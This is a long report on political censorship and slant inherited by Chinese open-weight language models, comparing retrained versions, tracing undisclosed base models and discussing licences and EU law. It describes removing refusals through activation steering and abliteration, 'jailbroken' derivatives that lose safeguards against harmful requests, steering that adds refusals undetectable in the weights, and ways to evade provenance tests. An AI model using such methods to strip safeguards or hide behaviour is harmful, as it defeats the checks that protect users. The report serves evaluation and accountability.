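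Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* describes a test set of over 1,000 multilingual examples, which human annotators and model judges used to measure how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. The card also reports that R1 1776 matched R1 on maths and reasoning benchmarks, and calls the model "unbiased, accurate, and factual". However, because the political test measured evasion, a model could pass it by answering every question with confident errors.

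Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1 1776 on the 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors and found no refusals and no stock pro-government answers. They then prompted the original R1 in a way that bypassed its refusals and compared the two models' accuracy on 600 of the prompts. Two OpenAI models served as judges. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answer more accurate in 58.17% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%.

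In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1's explanation, Qin was not a student leader in 1989, and he signed the charter but did not write it.

With 600 comparisons, the 58% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 62%, so the preference is probably real. Its meaning is less clear, because the judges had to pick a winner without a list of expected facts, and a model that makes more claims gives them more errors to find. The result is decent evidence that retraining did not make R1's answers more accurate, and weaker evidence that it made them worse.

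It also suggests that R1 had already learned much of the information it was withholding. If so, a correction mostly has to teach the model to give that information, and training it on facts it never learned might teach it to guess.

Naseh and colleagues also compared R1 and R1 1776 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased on China. GPT-4.1 judged the original R1's answers closer to o3-mini-high's 69.83% of the time. They conclude that R1 1776 may still be biased, but the comparison doesn't show in which direction. Training a model on thousands of examples of what the Chinese government hides could plausibly give it the opposite slant. The errors about Qin fit that explanation because they made a dissident seem more central to famous events than he was, but they come from one answer, which is far too little to establish a pattern.

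R1 1776's clean result on refusals applies only to English. A developer with the username xlr8harder gave several models 50 politically sensitive requests, such as one for an essay on censorship under China's Great Firewall. R1 1776 refused many of them when asked in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less willing to answer in Chinese than in English, so DeepSeek's training may not explain all of the refusals.

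Other people have made 12 quantised versions and 11 further fine-tunes of R1 1776, according to its Hugging Face page. Each needs its own test, because Rager and colleagues found that quantisation brought refusals back in the smaller version of the model.

### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft retrained R1 on about 460,000 examples. The model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, lists about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases. The other 110,000 came from Tulu 3, a public training dataset, and covered safety and when a model should decline a request.

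According to the Azure edition of Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft used R1 itself to generate the reasoning and final answers for both sets. This probably helped preserve the model's abilities, because answers in R1's own style require smaller changes to its weights. But R1 can answer a question fully and still frame it the way the Chinese government would, so the training data may have contained some of the slant that Microsoft wanted to remove. Microsoft warns in the model card that MAI-DS-R1 may retain biases from R1.

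Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics, in 11 languages. The model answered 99.3% of them, the same share as R1 1776. (The model card has "blocked 99.3%", evidently a slip for "unblocked".) Its answers also scored higher than R1 1776's for relevance to the question, on a scale from 0 to 4. A relevant answer that repeats the official line would still score well on both measures.

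These figures are hard to reconcile with xlr8harder's. If R1 1776 answered 99.3% of Microsoft's prompts, it failed on only about 23 across all the languages. If Chinese was one of the 11 languages and had an equal share of about 300 prompts, the model refused at most 8% of the Chinese prompts. Perhaps xlr8harder's requests were harder, because they asked the model to write criticism and not just to answer questions. The two tests may also have used copies of the model stored at different precision. A buyer who saw only one of these results would get a misleading picture of R1 1776 in Chinese.

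Microsoft also gave the models 320 requests from HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful or illegal content. MAI-DS-R1 complied less often than R1 or R1 1776, presumably because of the safety examples. So a developer can remove political refusals without weakening a model's other safeguards if it trains for both. These results don't show whether Perplexity's retraining weakened R1's safeguards, because R1 1776 could comply more often than MAI-DS-R1 and still match R1.

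Microsoft found that its model matched R1 in general ability and slightly outperformed R1 1776, which had a "significant regression" on a test of maths in Chinese. Perplexity had reported no loss in maths, but both findings could be right if its benchmarks were mostly in English. Microsoft was comparing its own model with another company's, but its finding is specific enough for others to check. It also suggests that retraining may cause damage in a language the developer isn't testing.

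Corrections go out of date. Microsoft stopped collecting training data for MAI-DS-R1, its retrained version of DeepSeek's R1, in March 2025, according to its *MAI-DS-R1-FP8 data summary card*. DeepSeek later replaced R1 with R1-0528, and Microsoft's changes to the old weights did not carry over to the new ones. Colville and colleagues place R1-0528 among the models with the most information guidance. OpenRouter routes requests to companies that host models, and its *MAI DS R1* page shows that none of those companies has served MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025.

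### Sakana AI's Namazu

A more recent correction has a less impressive result, perhaps because its developer measured something harder. The Japanese company Sakana AI built Namazu by adapting Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to Japanese business use and tuning it to refuse less on certain topics and show less bias. On FairPoliticsQA, Sakana's in-house test of whether answers stay neutral or lean towards one country's values, Kimi K2.6 scored 34.10% and Namazu scored 56.30%. Sakana reports that Namazu kept the base model's performance in maths, general knowledge and coding.

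The share of answers that failed the test fell from about 66% to 44%. How much of Kimi's slant remains depends on how an unrelated model would score. If a good unrelated model failed 10% of the time, the remaining share would be (44 − 10) ÷ (66 − 10), or about 60%. If it failed 40% of the time, the remaining share would be about 15%. Sakana built the test and sells the model, so an outside check would be useful here too. Still, a company choosing a base model should probably expect results more like Sakana's than like Perplexity's 100%, because Perplexity's figure counts only refusals and stock answers.

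### Editing internal activations

Instead of retraining a model on new answers, a developer can edit its activations or weights directly. To reduce refusals, researchers compare the model's activations on prompts it refuses with those on prompts it answers, and use the average difference as a marker of refusal. They can then shift the activations away from refusal whenever the model runs, which is called activation steering, or change the weights permanently, as in the abliterated models.

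*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), a paper from Multiverse Computing, applied steering to Chinese models. The researchers used a model judge to identify refusals, which could include state-aligned answers that contained no apology. By this measure, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking refused 92.35% of political prompts before steering, and the researchers report that steering removed almost all of this behaviour. Steering was less effective on two models with 4 billion parameters, where the refusal rate fell from 81.47% to 34.71% and from 89.12% to 32.65%.

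The researchers also report that the 80-billion-parameter model still refused harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard safety test, and did nearly as well as before on general benchmarks. They tried many settings and chose the one that cut refusals by the desired amount while changing ordinary answers the least. The preserved safety refusals are encouraging, because a cruder edit can easily remove them along with refusals on censored topics. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) notes that the two kinds of refusal resemble each other.

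Many people who edit models want to remove every refusal. Colville and colleagues report that the second-most-downloaded derivative of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a "jailbroken" version whose author disclaims responsibility for any harm. A business that picks such a model to avoid Chinese censorship also gives up the safeguards against dangerous requests.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that corrections have side effects because post-training changes the same weights that encode a model's knowledge and skills. A developer therefore can't remove it like a filter to recover a neutral model. Lin recommends treating fine-tuning as substantive training and testing for regressions and shifts in values.

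Developers may disagree about which refusals are faults. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes an American case, in which an edit to a military-tuned version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b raised the share of questions the model answered by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its performance on other military tasks by 2% on average. The researchers want a military model that never refuses, and argue that this will take deeper training. OpenAI might well consider some of the same refusals necessary safeguards in a model that anyone can download.

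Editing out refusals can leave other kinds of slant in place, as with the abliterated Qwen in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*. Ko, who ran that audit, also tried to steer the slant directly. An edit aimed at the gap between Simplified and Traditional Chinese failed. Another, built from statements that favour Taiwan's constitutional position, raised scores on new statements by only 0.04 to 0.06 on the scale from −1 to +1. Reversing that edit lowered the scores by a larger amount.

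Steering did even worse in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026). None of the 30 settings tested on Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained-only model, recovered any of the five suppressed facts. Such a model may never have learned to refuse, in which case steering would have no single barrier to remove.

A more selective edit would target the official line directly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies internal features in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that correspond to alignment with the Chinese government. The researchers tested each feature by turning it up and down while the model answered neutrally worded questions about China. If features like these prove reliable, developers could reduce or increase a slant without touching the refusals they want to keep. García-Ferrero and colleagues' method can also add refusals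 on a chosen topic. Because steering leaves the weights unchanged, nobody could detect the added refusals by inspecting the model file.

### System prompts and web search

A system prompt is much cheaper than retraining and needs no access to the weights. Ko gave the abliterated Qwen a four-sentence system prompt, and its Taiwan score rose from between −0.15 and +0.20 to between +0.93 and +0.97 in all three scripts. The prompt overrode the slant but arguably replaced one official position with another, since the model's answers now favoured Taiwan even on contested statements about sovereignty. A deployer who wanted a neutral model would need to write a different prompt and test it.

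A prompt also covers only what its author thought of, and it doesn't travel with the weights.

Web search changes the material a model works from. Colville and colleagues tested this by putting the same questions to two forms of Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking, the downloadable model without internet access and the chatbot on Moonshot's international website with it. The offline model closely followed Chinese government narratives on subjects including Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. When they asked it in English about organising cross-border protests, without naming a country, it answered as if Chinese law applied.

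The online version gave balanced answers about religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Some other answers, including ones about Xinjiang, began by drawing on international sources, then stopped, and a refusal message appeared. Colville and colleagues link this to a filter that Moonshot registered with the Chinese internet regulator in 2024. A developer who uses Moonshot's own service may therefore get both better sources and an extra layer of censorship.

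Search is probably the main reason for the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because Moonshot had also given the online version additional training. A cleaner test would run the downloadable weights with and without a search tool. Naseh and colleagues found some indirect evidence for the search explanation. R1 censored direct questions on sensitive topics, but they saw no censorship when they gave it articles on such topics to summarise or translate. Answering a question from retrieved articles is closer to summarising than answering it without them.

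Search can also introduce a slant. When Colville and colleagues asked Kimi for Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes, the offline version recommended none. With search, it put the same study tour of southern Xinjiang first in all six attempts. One of the universities behind the tour has worked with Xinjiang government bodies on international messaging. Requests about Tibetan or Taiwanese culture produced several international sources. Few users would recognise the study tour recommendation as guidance, so it is harder to detect than a refusal.

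The available sources also vary by language. Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, using ten false claims that favour China. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the sources and systems the tools rely on, since state-sponsored content heavily influences Mandarin-language websites. A developer who adds search to fix a model's Chinese answers therefore needs to control which sites the search uses.

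### What a correction costs

The computation for a retraining run like Perplexity's is tiny. A common estimate for training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token: about two to process the token and about four to work out how the weights should change. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained the underlying V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens each, Perplexity's 40,000 examples came to 80 million tokens.

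Retraining: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Pretraining: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Retraining therefore takes about 1/185,000 of the computation. Even with examples of 5,000 tokens and three passes through the data, it would take about 1/25,000. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could finish one pass through the original 80 million tokens in about 12 hours, which would cost under $40 at $3 an hour.

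One processor can't do this, however, because the model wouldn't fit in its memory. Different tokens use different parts of R1, so all 671 billion weights must be available. Ordinary training also stores several other numbers for each weight, which brings the total to roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 10.7 terabytes, before counting activations. Holding that much takes about 135 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If they could share the work perfectly, they would finish the arithmetic in under six minutes, but in practice a team would rent them for days to set up, debug and repeat the run. Naseh and colleagues describe post-training a model of this size as beyond academic-scale resources, which the memory requirement explains better than the amount of arithmetic.

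An adapter would reduce the problem because the frozen weights need only about two bytes each and would fit on 17 such processors. However, an adapter may remove less of the slant.

People cost more than computing. The table below estimates the cost of a correction on the scale of R1 1776, assuming experts are paid $75 an hour and processors cost $3 an hour. The testing figure uses the earlier costs for a full test and two cheaper retests. The amounts of work are guesses, and the table leaves out engineers' salaries.

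| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Renting processors | 160 for three days | $35,000 |
| Choosing topics and documenting the facts | 300 topics, 4 hours each | $90,000 |
| Checking a tenth of the training answers | 4,000 answers, 10 minutes each | $50,000 |
| Testing | One full test and two retests | $30,000 |

The total is about $205,000, of which processors account for a sixth. Checking all 40,000 answers would add $450,000. The answers also have to be good in every language the product supports. People who know Chinese politics well and can judge an answer in Thai or Hindi may be hard to find at any price. Perplexity and Microsoft could presumably afford this, but a start-up often could not.

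A smaller model takes less memory to train, about 112 gigabytes (two processors) for 7 billion parameters, but the topics, facts and answers need as much expert work as for a larger one. Colville and colleagues suggest using the free computing power of the EU's AI Factories programme to retrain Chinese models. That would help with memory, but most of the cost would remain.

Sharing the expert work would help more, because once one team has documented the facts and checked the answers, another could use them to correct a different base model and would pay mainly for processors and testing. The second team would still have to test political answers, refusals of harmful requests and abilities in each language, or it could miss a loss of ability like R1 1776's in Chinese maths.

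Before paying for a correction, a developer could check whether another release, such as a sibling from the same originator, has less to correct. Colville and colleagues found almost no information guidance in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of R1. Naseh and colleagues found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, though they did not measure how it framed the rest.

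## Tracing which model a product was built on

A tester who doesn't know a product's base model can find a slant in its answers but can't tell whether the product inherited it. The formula for the remaining slant requires the base model's results. Knowing the base model also helps the tester choose which topics and languages to test and find which published research applies.

### What licences require a modifier to disclose

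Many popular open-weight models come under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. The MIT licence's main condition, which Moonshot AI kept in its *Modified MIT License* for Kimi K2, is that the copyright notice and permission text must accompany "all copies or substantial portions" of the software. The notice identifies a copyright holder in a text file, but it doesn't have to name the base model, and nothing has to appear in the product itself. Apache 2.0 also requires modifiers to mark the files they changed, but only when they give someone a copy. A company that runs the model on its own servers and sends customers only the answers isn't giving them a copy, so it can usually leave the base model unnamed.

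Moonshot added a stronger condition when it released Kimi K2 in July 2025 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A product that uses Kimi K2 or a derivative must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 on its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Software developers call such licences "badgeware", and Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, told the Open Source Initiative's discussion list that people were already arguing about the nature of the clause. Unlike the standard MIT and Apache terms, the clause would let ordinary users see which model a product was built on. But it exempts companies below both thresholds, which probably include most developers who modify the model.

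### Rakuten AI 3.0

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026. A government programme paid part of the training cost. Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model and credited "the best from the open source community" along with its own data, engineering and research. Three months earlier, Rakuten (2025) had referred to "the best models from the open source community", a clearer hint that it had started from someone else's weights. Neither announcement named DeepSeek.

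The model's answers made some Japanese users suspicious. According to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了*, relaying a report by the Chinese news site Guancha, the model gave Japan's position on the Senkaku Islands but also mentioned China's claim. It also listed Japanese war crimes, including those of Unit 731, the army's biological warfare unit. These answers are poor evidence of a Chinese base model. China does claim the islands, and historians have thoroughly documented Unit 731's crimes, so a good model from any country might have answered the same way.

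The configuration file, a short text file that comes with the weights and describes the model's structure to software, was better evidence. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) recounts that within hours of the release, developers noticed that the entry for the model's type read "deepseek_v3". Other entries also match DeepSeek-V3, including those for its 61 layers and 256 "experts" (blocks of weights that the model switches between). Rakuten's model card (2026) lists 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, which also matches DeepSeek-V3.

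But a configuration file describes a model's design, and a company can copy a published design and train its own weights. Thinking Machines Lab did roughly this with Inkling, whose architecture mainly follows DeepSeek-V3, according to 吴 (2026), in *中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Rakuten, however, responded to user complaints by adding a file with DeepSeek's MIT notice and the description "Add the permission notice". The notice could in principle cover only DeepSeek's code, but together with the matching dimensions and Rakuten's own reference to open-source models, it leaves little doubt that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights.

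Rakuten had not responded publicly when World Journal's article appeared, and in July 2026 its model card still named no base model. The article reports the view that Rakuten had not, strictly speaking, broken the law. That view seems generous about the first few hours, when the release lacked the notice that the MIT licence requires, but Rakuten met that condition by adding it.

The file also does not show which DeepSeek release Rakuten used. DeepSeek published the first V3 in December 2024 under a licence that restricted harmful uses, then released an updated V3 under the MIT licence in March 2025. Both have the same model type in their configuration files. A tester would need to know which one Rakuten started from, because the two releases could answer questions on political topics differently.

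The configuration file also doesn't show how much Rakuten changed the model. *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), from the technology site KOCPC, calls it a "DeepSeek V3 Rebrand", but a heavily retrained derivative would have the same configuration as an untouched copy.

磯野 and 熊谷 (2026) say in *日本とASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき非覇権型AI協力の枠組み*, a paper from a Japanese government-affiliated research institute, that the episode damaged trust in Japanese AI more widely. They blame companies' careless use of the term "domestic AI".

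In September 2026, HUMAIN, an AI company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented its HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Commenters noticed that its name and its total and active parameter counts matched those of M3 from the Chinese company MiniMax. According to Huxiu, the person who had announced the model then acknowledged that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax's model.

Disclosing a base model can be simple. *Sakana Namazu Small* (Sakana AI, 2026) names its base, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, in the opening paragraph and specifies that Sakana started from the version with pretraining only. The second detail matters to testers because developers usually add refusals in post-training. However, naming an American base is less awkward for a Japanese company than naming a Chinese one, so Sakana may have had little to lose by being open.

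### Cursor's Composer 2

Rakuten published its model's weights and configuration, so anyone could inspect them. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, offers its Composer 2 model only as a service. It launched the model in March 2026 without mentioning that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

A developer called Fynn identified Composer 2's base model within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn sent the Cursor software's traffic through a program that could read it, and found a request for a model named "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The "rl" probably stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. If Cursor had given the model a different internal name, as Fynn teasingly suggested,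 the interception would not have revealed the base model.

Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that it was a mistake to leave Kimi out of the launch announcement, and the company promised to name the base next time. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

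That ratio is weak evidence of how much behaviour was inherited, since Cursor trained mostly on code. Only testing Composer 2 could show how much of Kimi's political behaviour it has kept.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published later that month, names Kimi K2.5 as the base and explains the choice. Cursor compared candidate bases on how well they predicted its own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing information, and also considered how efficiently they would run. None of these criteria would detect a slant. Xinhua reports that Cursor used the same base for Composer 2.5 in May. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is now training models from scratch, so it may not use that base for much longer.

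It is unclear whether Cursor broke Kimi K2.5's licence, which has a display clause like Kimi K2's. Cursor announced in November 2025 that its revenue exceeded $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month, which is well over the threshold. VentureBeat suggests the company may not have met the attribution requirement at first. But in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described its access to the model through Fireworks AI as "part of an authorized commercial partnership". A commercial agreement can replace a public licence's terms, so Moonshot may have agreed that Cursor didn't need to display the name.

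If it did, the agreement settled the matter between the two companies but left users uninformed. VentureBeat points out that Cursor was worth nearly $30 billion partly because investors saw it as an AI research company, and that some business and government customers care whether a supplier's technology is Chinese. Both give a modifier reason not to disclose which model it built on, and an originator that is being paid has little reason to object.

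### How licence information disappears along a lineage

The Rakuten and Cursor cases each involve one company building on one base model. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines longer chains of derivatives. Some originators attach ethical-use terms to a model, such as a ban on using it for surveillance or malware. The study looked at how far down a chain anyone could still tell from public information whether such terms applied.

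Researchers collected information on 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and one it came from. Their software identified these links from the tags and descriptions that uploaders had written and from telltale repository names. The researchers used GPT-5 to check the results for 417 repositories. The software and GPT-5 agreed well on which models were parents, with an F1 score of 94% (a measure that accounts for both missed and false links). The software did worse on repositories that GPT-5 classified as having no parent, leaving only 69% of them without one.

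A simple program then scored each licence text for ethical-use terms. On 200 licences that a person and GPT-5 had also labelled, 96% of the licences it flagged contained such terms, and it flagged 91% of the licences that contained them. The researchers identified 1,916 original models with ethical-use terms, then traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away.

Evidence of the terms halved every 1.31 steps. On a curve that starts at 100%, the share of descendants that still show the terms after h steps is

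2^(−h ÷ 1.31)

which is 59% after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four. The terms vanish because each modifier has to restate them. Fine-tuning a model copies its abilities into the new weights automatically, but nothing copies the licence text into the new model's description.

A descendant without visible terms might still have a clear status, for instance if its licence and those of all its ancestors are plainly permissive. Xu and colleagues therefore also counted the models whose status a reader could not determine because the licence was missing or the evidence further up the lineage was missing or contradictory. At seven steps, 91% of models were undecidable. The researchers call this step the "governance horizon", the first at which at least 80% of models are undecidable.

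The choice of 80% makes the problem seem to start further from the original model than it does. One step from the original, 62% of models were already undecidable. The share fell below half at some points between two and four steps, then rose to 74% at six. Most derivatives are only a few steps from an original model, so the first-step figure probably matters more in practice than the horizon.

Merged models carried a permissive licence more often when only some of their parents had ethical-use terms (6.6%) than when all of them did (4.5%). The gap remained after several statistical adjustments, but it is small, and differences in the models' ages could explain part of it.

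This study includes only lineages that modifiers disclosed at least in part. Rakuten AI 3.0, released under an Apache licence with no named parent, would have counted as an original model with clear terms. The true share of derivatives whose obligations nobody can trace is therefore probably higher than in Xu and colleagues' figures.

#### The comparison with software packages

To find out whether all open sharing loses information this quickly, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main public collection of Python software packages. They started from packages under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes software built on GPL code to share it under the same terms. They then scored the licences of packages further down the chain from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42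 for the next three, whereas the models' terms kept falling towards zero.

This is probably because a Python package usually doesn't work if its developer leaves a required package out of the list that the installation software reads, while a derivative model runs without any mention of its base.

The comparison is suggestive but loose. Strictness is not the same as traceability. The researchers also excluded packages whose licence they could not identify, although missing licences were the largest problem among the models. And software packages usually refer to one another rather than containing each other's code. Still, the contrast supports requiring a machine-readable record of a model's parents instead of relying on each modifier to write a good description.

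#### Simulated remedies

Xu and colleagues also simulated three rules that Hugging Face could apply to models with missing licences. Under the first, a model takes on its ancestors' strictest terms. Under the second, it takes on its ancestors' terms only if those terms all agree. Under the third, mandatory declaration, a model inherits terms where it can, and the platform otherwise treats it as restricted. The table gives the average horizon, in steps, when the rule applies to different shares of these models. Without any rule, the horizon is 7.

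| Rule | 25% reached | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit the strictest terms | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 | over 30 |
| Inherit if all ancestors agree | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | over 30 |
| Mandatory declaration | 7.3 | 8.5 | 19.8 | over 30 |

The two inheritance rules need near-complete enforcement because many lineages contain no ancestor with a clear licence, leaving nothing to inherit. Mandatory declaration gives even those models a definite status and begins to work at moderate enforcement, though at 50% it adds only 1.5 steps. At 75% the average is 19.8, but individual runs ranged from 8 to over 30 and the point estimate was 9, so the average is weak evidence of a large effect.

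Part of the improvement arises because the simulation counts a model's status as decidable once the model is labelled "restricted", even if nobody knows the original terms and the label may be wrong. A platform might reasonably prefer this cautious default, but it doesn't help a developer find out what the originator required.

Xu and colleagues measured licence evidence, not model behaviour. A derivative seven steps from Qwen could have lost every trace of Qwen's licence but kept much of Qwen's slant, or the reverse. Legal obligations can also outlast the evidence of them. The study is still relevant to inherited behaviour because testers rely on the same voluntary descriptions to trace a model's ancestors. The researchers recommend records that don't depend on each modifier's goodwill, such as cryptographic proof of origin or a register of derivatives kept by the platform.

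### Testing weights for a common origin

When a modifier won't name the base model, a tester can look for signs of it in the modified model. The strongest tests compare weights, so the tester needs a copy of both models.

In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University published a test of whether two models started from separate random weights. It relies on the thousands of units in each layer having no natural order. Swapping two units, together with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. If two developers train separate models of the same design, there is no reason for unit 500 in one to resemble unit 500 in the other. Fine-tuning changes each unit a little but leaves it in the same place, so the units of a derivative still line up with those of its base model.

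The tester measures how similar the two models are, unit by unit, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures again. The result is

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled copies)

If the models are independent, the original order is no more likely than any shuffled one to give the best match. With 99 shuffles, it has a 1% chance of doing so by luck, and more shuffles can lower this false-alarm rate. The rate doesn't depend on what the models trained on, so a false alarm is no more likely when two companies used much the same web text. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including some with a great deal of further training.

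A modifier could hide a model's origin from the simple version of the test by shuffling the model's units before publishing it. Zhu and colleagues' more robust version first works out which units correspond, and it can also compare models of different designs. It identified which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Unlike the simple version, it has no mathematically guaranteed false-alarm rate, although in their experiments it behaved as if it did.

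Other weight tests have produced no false alarms, but their results leave more uncertainty about how rare false alarms are. Boyi Zeng and colleagues published one in October 2025 that made no errors on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. Some of the related models had undergone continued pretraining on up to 5.5 trillion tokens. Even with no false alarms in 90 unrelated pairs, the true false-alarm rate could be about 3%, by the same calculation as for a model that never refuses in a test.

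In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared how the spread of the weights changed from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It found a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had built on Qwen, which Huawei denied. A correlation that high is weak evidence that one model was built on another until someone has shown how often unrelated models score as high.

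### Testing outputs and planted fingerprints

An outsider can see only the answers that a hosted product like Composer 2 gives. In 2025, Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena published a test that needs only those answers. The tester gives the same prompts to the suspected derivative, the possible base and several unrelated models, and counts how often each other model's next word matches the suspected derivative's. Suppose that over 1,000 prompts the possible base matches 620 times and the closest unrelated model matches 500 times. The gap of 12 percentage points is more than five times its standard error of about 2.2 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

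The test found 80% to 90% of the related pairs in two collections totalling over 600 models, and 5% to 10% of the pairs it flagged were unrelated. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, under a hundredth of Kimi K2.5's size, so results for very large models could differ. The test also depends on seeing the model's plain output. Cursor's product adds its own instructions, files and tools to every request, which would make a fair comparison much harder.

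A tester who doesn't suspect a particular base model has to compare the product with many, and each comparison adds to the risk of a false match. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate and the tester tries 100 unrelated base models, the chance of at least one false match is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. Lowering the rate to 0.01% per comparison reduces that chance to about 1%, but the test will then miss more real derivatives.

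Originators can run a test that others usually can't, because it requires knowing the order of the training data. Models tend to retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and a derivative keeps some of this pattern. Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues showed in 2025 that an originator who had shuffled its training data could check whether another model's retention of the text tracked that order. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, the probability of a match this close by chance was at most about one in 100 million. Pythia and OLMo are unusual in having public training data. For Kimi K2.5, only Moonshot could run the test, and nobody else could easily check its result.

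An originator can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a strange, fixed reply to a secret prompt. An unrelated model is extremely unlikely to give the same reply. The method works only if the originator planned ahead and is willing to use the secret prompt. A modifier can sometimes erase the reply by further training or weaken it by merging the model with another, and a deployer who finds the prompt can block it.

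Distillation is harder to trace with any of these methods. A student model that starts from its own random weights is independent of its teacher by Zhu and colleagues' definition, so a weight test will correctly find no relation even if the student has copied the teacher's slant. A weight test would match the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs to Llama, and a tester who stopped there would never compare it with R1. An output test may detect a resemblance to the teacher, but it can't easily distinguish a student from a model built from the teacher's weights.

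Developers usually merge models that share a base, so the merged model still resembles that base, but it may be impossible to separate what each fine-tune contributed. Two fine-tunes of Qwen will also match each other, although neither came from the other. A match shows that two models are related, but the tester still needs release dates or other records to work out how.

Anyone with enough storage and computing power could run a weight test on Rakuten AI 3.0 and the DeepSeek-V3 releases, because all of them are downloadable. The closest match would probably be the release Rakuten started from. The same test on Composer 2 would need Cursor's cooperation.

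## European Union law on modified models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose model, such as DeepSeek's R1, can perform a wide range of tasks. A system is a product, such as a chatbot, built around a model. A company can have extensive duties under one set of rules and almost none under the other, so whether anyone must deal with an inherited slant depends partly on which set applies.

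The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postpones most duties for high-risk systems but doesn't change those of general-purpose model providers.

### Model providers, system providers and deployers

The provider of a model is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that organisation is based. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. R1's training took over 30 times that much. Uploading a model's weights to a download site counts as placing the model on the market, and the provider is the uploader, not the site. R1's provider is therefore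 DeepSeek, not Hugging Face.

A model provider must write technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, so a developer whose licence makes its model easy to build on may not have to explain the model to those who modify it.

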